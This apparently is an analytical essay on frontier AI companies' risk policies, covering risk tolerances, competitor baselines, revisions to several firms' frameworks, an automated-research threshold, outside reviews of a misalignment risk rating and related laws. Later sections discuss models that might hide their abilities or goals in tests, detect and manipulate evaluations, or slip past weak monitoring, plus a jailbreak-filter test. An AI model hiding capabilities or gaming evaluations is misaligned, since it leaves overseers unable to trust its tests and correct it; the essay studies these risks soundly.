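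Suppose a developer will accept at most one additional biological attack every 100 years because of its model. It estimates that ten groups a year would try to use the model for an attack. It also estimates that a model scoring above 60% on the laboratory test would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Without safeguards, the model would then add

10 × 0.04 = 0.4 attacks a year

The tolerance is 0.01 a year, so the safeguards have to stop at least 97.5% of the groups. Under the developer's rule, a model scoring above 60% would need safeguards that stop at least 97.5% of attempts.

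Engineers can test both halves of that rule, but not the estimate of ten groups, which matters just as much. With 50 groups, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5%. A developer who publishes only the rule "above 60%, add strong safeguards" leaves out the tolerated risk, the number of attackers and the required strength of the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the 60% is cautious or reckless.

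Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frontier AI risk policies of 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most serious gaps included the lack of numerical risk tolerances and of capability thresholds at which a developer would pause. A low score shows that a policy lacks what would be expected of a nuclear operator, but it is weaker evidence of how the company behaves.

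*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are poor and models improve quickly. That seems right for thresholds that trigger more testing. It is harder to accept for thresholds used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a company can then present a rough number as if it settled the question.

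### Added risk, and added to what

Some policies also consider how much risk a model adds to what already exists. The result depends on the baseline. Suppose that without advanced AI, attackers would have a 1% chance a year of causing a certain catastrophe. The models already on the market raise that chance to 1.6%, and one company's new model would raise it to 1.8%. If the company limits added risk to 0.5 percentage points and measures from today's market, the new model adds 0.2 points and passes. If it measures from a world without advanced AI, the added risk is 0.8 points and the model fails.

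A limit measured against today's market is loosest when competitors are reckless. Attackers tend to use whichever model is least protected, so releasing a poorly protected model may add a lot of risk if competitors' models are well protected, but almost none if a competitor already offers a similar model without protection. Two companies could each justify a release by pointing to the other's, although neither release would have been acceptable alone.

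Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. For new weapons, it compares what a team could do with a model to what the team could do otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This test doesn't get easier to pass as AI improves. But Anthropic can also argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

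OpenAI has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It first has to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta made the comparison with other models part of the threshold. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which excluded any ability that other models already provided, however dangerous.

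A company that can't control its competitors has good reason to ask how much its own decision changes the risk. A regulator should focus on the total risk, because the people exposed bear the risk from every model at once.

### How the limits have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models that could do catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed from the start to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. But version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

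Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

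The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give assurances about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company can do more to raise industry standards if its own models are among the best.

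The collective action argument has some merit. But in the game with two developers, a strict limit at only one of them still removed about half of the harm to outsiders, so a unilateral limit is still quite useful, though less so than a common one. To justify dropping it, Anthropic also has to rely on its claim that a safety-minded company at the frontier makes the others safer. That claim could be true, but it is hard to test, and it would justify what a company with investors would want to do anyway.

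Version 3 tightened some other requirements. Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports, set public safety goals and grade itself on them. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. But Anthropic used to share fully unredacted reports with all its regular-clearance staff, and since July it has only promised to share them with at least 200 employees.

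Smaller revisions can matter because of their timing. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, eight days before its next security standard first applied to a new model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of users getting unguarded access, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly change it. The explanation is plausible, but a requirement that gets easier just before it applies gives little protection against motivated reasoning.

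OpenAI made the largest change to its risk policy in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The condition about rivals loosened the policy, but the change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI used to rate models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good protection could count as medium risk. It now rates a model's ability before safeguards.

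OpenAI also stopped tracking mass manipulation as a severe risk and left it to the rules for using its products. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the update focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for minimising them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism is that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, adds that the framework covers only threats that somebody has already named and can measure, so an unfamiliar danger wouldn't cross any threshold.

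The other two companies moved towards stricter policies. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added new capability levels and raised the security standard for models with a risk of misuse, to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new framework as significantly more rigorous than the old one. The framework now covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

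### A threshold that Anthropic met by expecting to

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it is partly numerical. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because AI is doing the research. The doubling must also look likely to lead to further acceleration.

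Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

Anthropic's threshold also depends on the baseline. To meet it, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. If the fastest rate were a twelvefold improvement a year, doubling it would mean two years' progress in one, or a 144-fold improvement. If the expected rate were tenfold a year, a 100-fold improvement would double that rate without meeting the threshold.

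Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. A week before 15 July, Anthropic had revised the threshold to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. The revision has a sensible purpose, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also ruled out one way the threshold could already have been crossed.

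METR reviewed the private version of the report and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. With a normal rate of nine times a year, that would be a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models hadn't crossed the threshold.

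Five days later Anthropic announced, in an amended version of its IPO filing with the US financial regulator, that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were the overall pace of its progress and what it expected future models to do, not what current models had already shown. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

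Allowing expectations to count is a good idea in principle, because a developer who waits for proof may act too late. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic disclosed that it had noticed one acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about what the evidence meant.

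Crossing the threshold had modest consequences. Anthropic's plans for this point are to do ambitious research on security, check systematically for misalignment, keep complete logs of critical AI development inside the company, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. AI systems would search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic had already started some of this work. The industry recommendation at this point is security strong enough to resist the most capable states, but Anthropic isn't bound by it.

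It isn't clear whether the announcement triggered all the duties that depend on the threshold. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that its progress had crossed the threshold but hadn't named a model, so a company could reasonably read the rule as requiring the review or not.

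Anthropic may have had less reason than most companies to avoid finding out that it had crossed its threshold. Crossing didn't oblige it to stop anything, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are speeding up its own research. A company can more easily be honest about crossing a threshold when the consequences are mild, but such a threshold also restrains the company less.

### A low risk that reviewers couldn't confirm

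In the same August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". It supported the new rating by arguing that models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely. It also argued that its safeguards would probably catch anything that did go wrong.

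An argument of this kind is useful because it can still hold if one of its claims turns out to be false. A misaligned model isn't a catastrophe if it is too weak to do much, and a capable one may be harmless if it is well aligned. The claims help less if they all depend on the same evidence. For example, a model that could hide its abilities in tests could probably also hide its goals.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess in October that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples in the private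 version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is more serious than the disagreement about reasons. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would give a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high, then a rating of "low" brings that 20% down only to

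(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 16%

If the methods wrongly gave a "low" rating only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1.4%. A developer could therefore stay within its limit in every report while telling readers very little.

If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, a more capable model is less safe, and the company then has to rely on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found unconvincing. Anthropic announced in November that its models are improving unusually fast, so a judgement made in July based on limited abilities could be out of date by the following spring.

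Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who depends on a company's permission is a weak substitute for a regulator, but the public learned much more from this review than it could have from the company's rating alone.

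### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to have policies like these. GovAI points out that lawmakers built on the companies' own frameworks, which may be why the laws mostly have the same structure.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must describe and justify how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk or of the model's tendencies to misbehave. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, and the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Another measure requires the developer to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

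California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do about those capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

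None of these laws states an acceptable probability of catastrophe. It is as if regulators required every drone company to publish a crash limit and obey it, but let each company choose the number. Publication helps because people can compare the limits and object to bad ones. But because each company must obey the limit it publishes, it has a reason to choose a looser one.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing a separate document for legal purposes. Calvin criticised Anthropic's as weaker than its other policy because it has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. In OpenAI's case, the law added a risk that the company's main framework leaves out. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the European Code specifies. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from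 its main framework a year earlier.

### Whether a developer could draw the curve

Anthropic's statements about benefits are probably the nearest thing in these policies to a trade-off curve. The August report included a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier of AI. But a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks is only one point on the curve, and it can justify almost any level of risk if the benefits are large. Fischhoff's objection to fixed limits also applies here, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A developer could release a model with stricter filters, offer it to fewer customers, wait three months or keep it for research. No developer appears to have published estimates of catastrophic risk and benefit for a range of such options.

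In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so they should ask how to build it as well as whether to. Someone who accepts this needs to know how much risk each way of building AI removes and what developers would give up to use it.

Current estimates aren't good enough to draw the whole trade-off curve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. If experts can't agree whether a risk is low or very low, a chart that puts it at 0.3% would be misleading.

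A developer may be able to compare the risks of two options more reliably than it can estimate either risk. Suppose it estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a full release and 0.05% from a release with closer monitoring, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the ranges overlap heavily. If both estimates depend on the same unknown, such as whether the model is misaligned at all, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and monitoring may halve the risk whatever its true size. The developer could then choose the way of reducing risk that sacrifices the least, but it still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

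For misuse, developers can already measure part of the trade-off. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of filters on its model's inputs and outputs, using thousands of artificial attempts to get around its safeguards. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing required by about 24%. The results with and without filters are two points on the trade-off curve, and testing filters of different strengths would add more. Such results show what customers give up for each increase in protection, but not how likely an attack is.

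Loss of control is much harder to measure in this way because a capable model, unlike a filter, may detect that engineers are testing it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If that happens, a developer could publish a curve on which each new model looks safer while the actual risk goes up.
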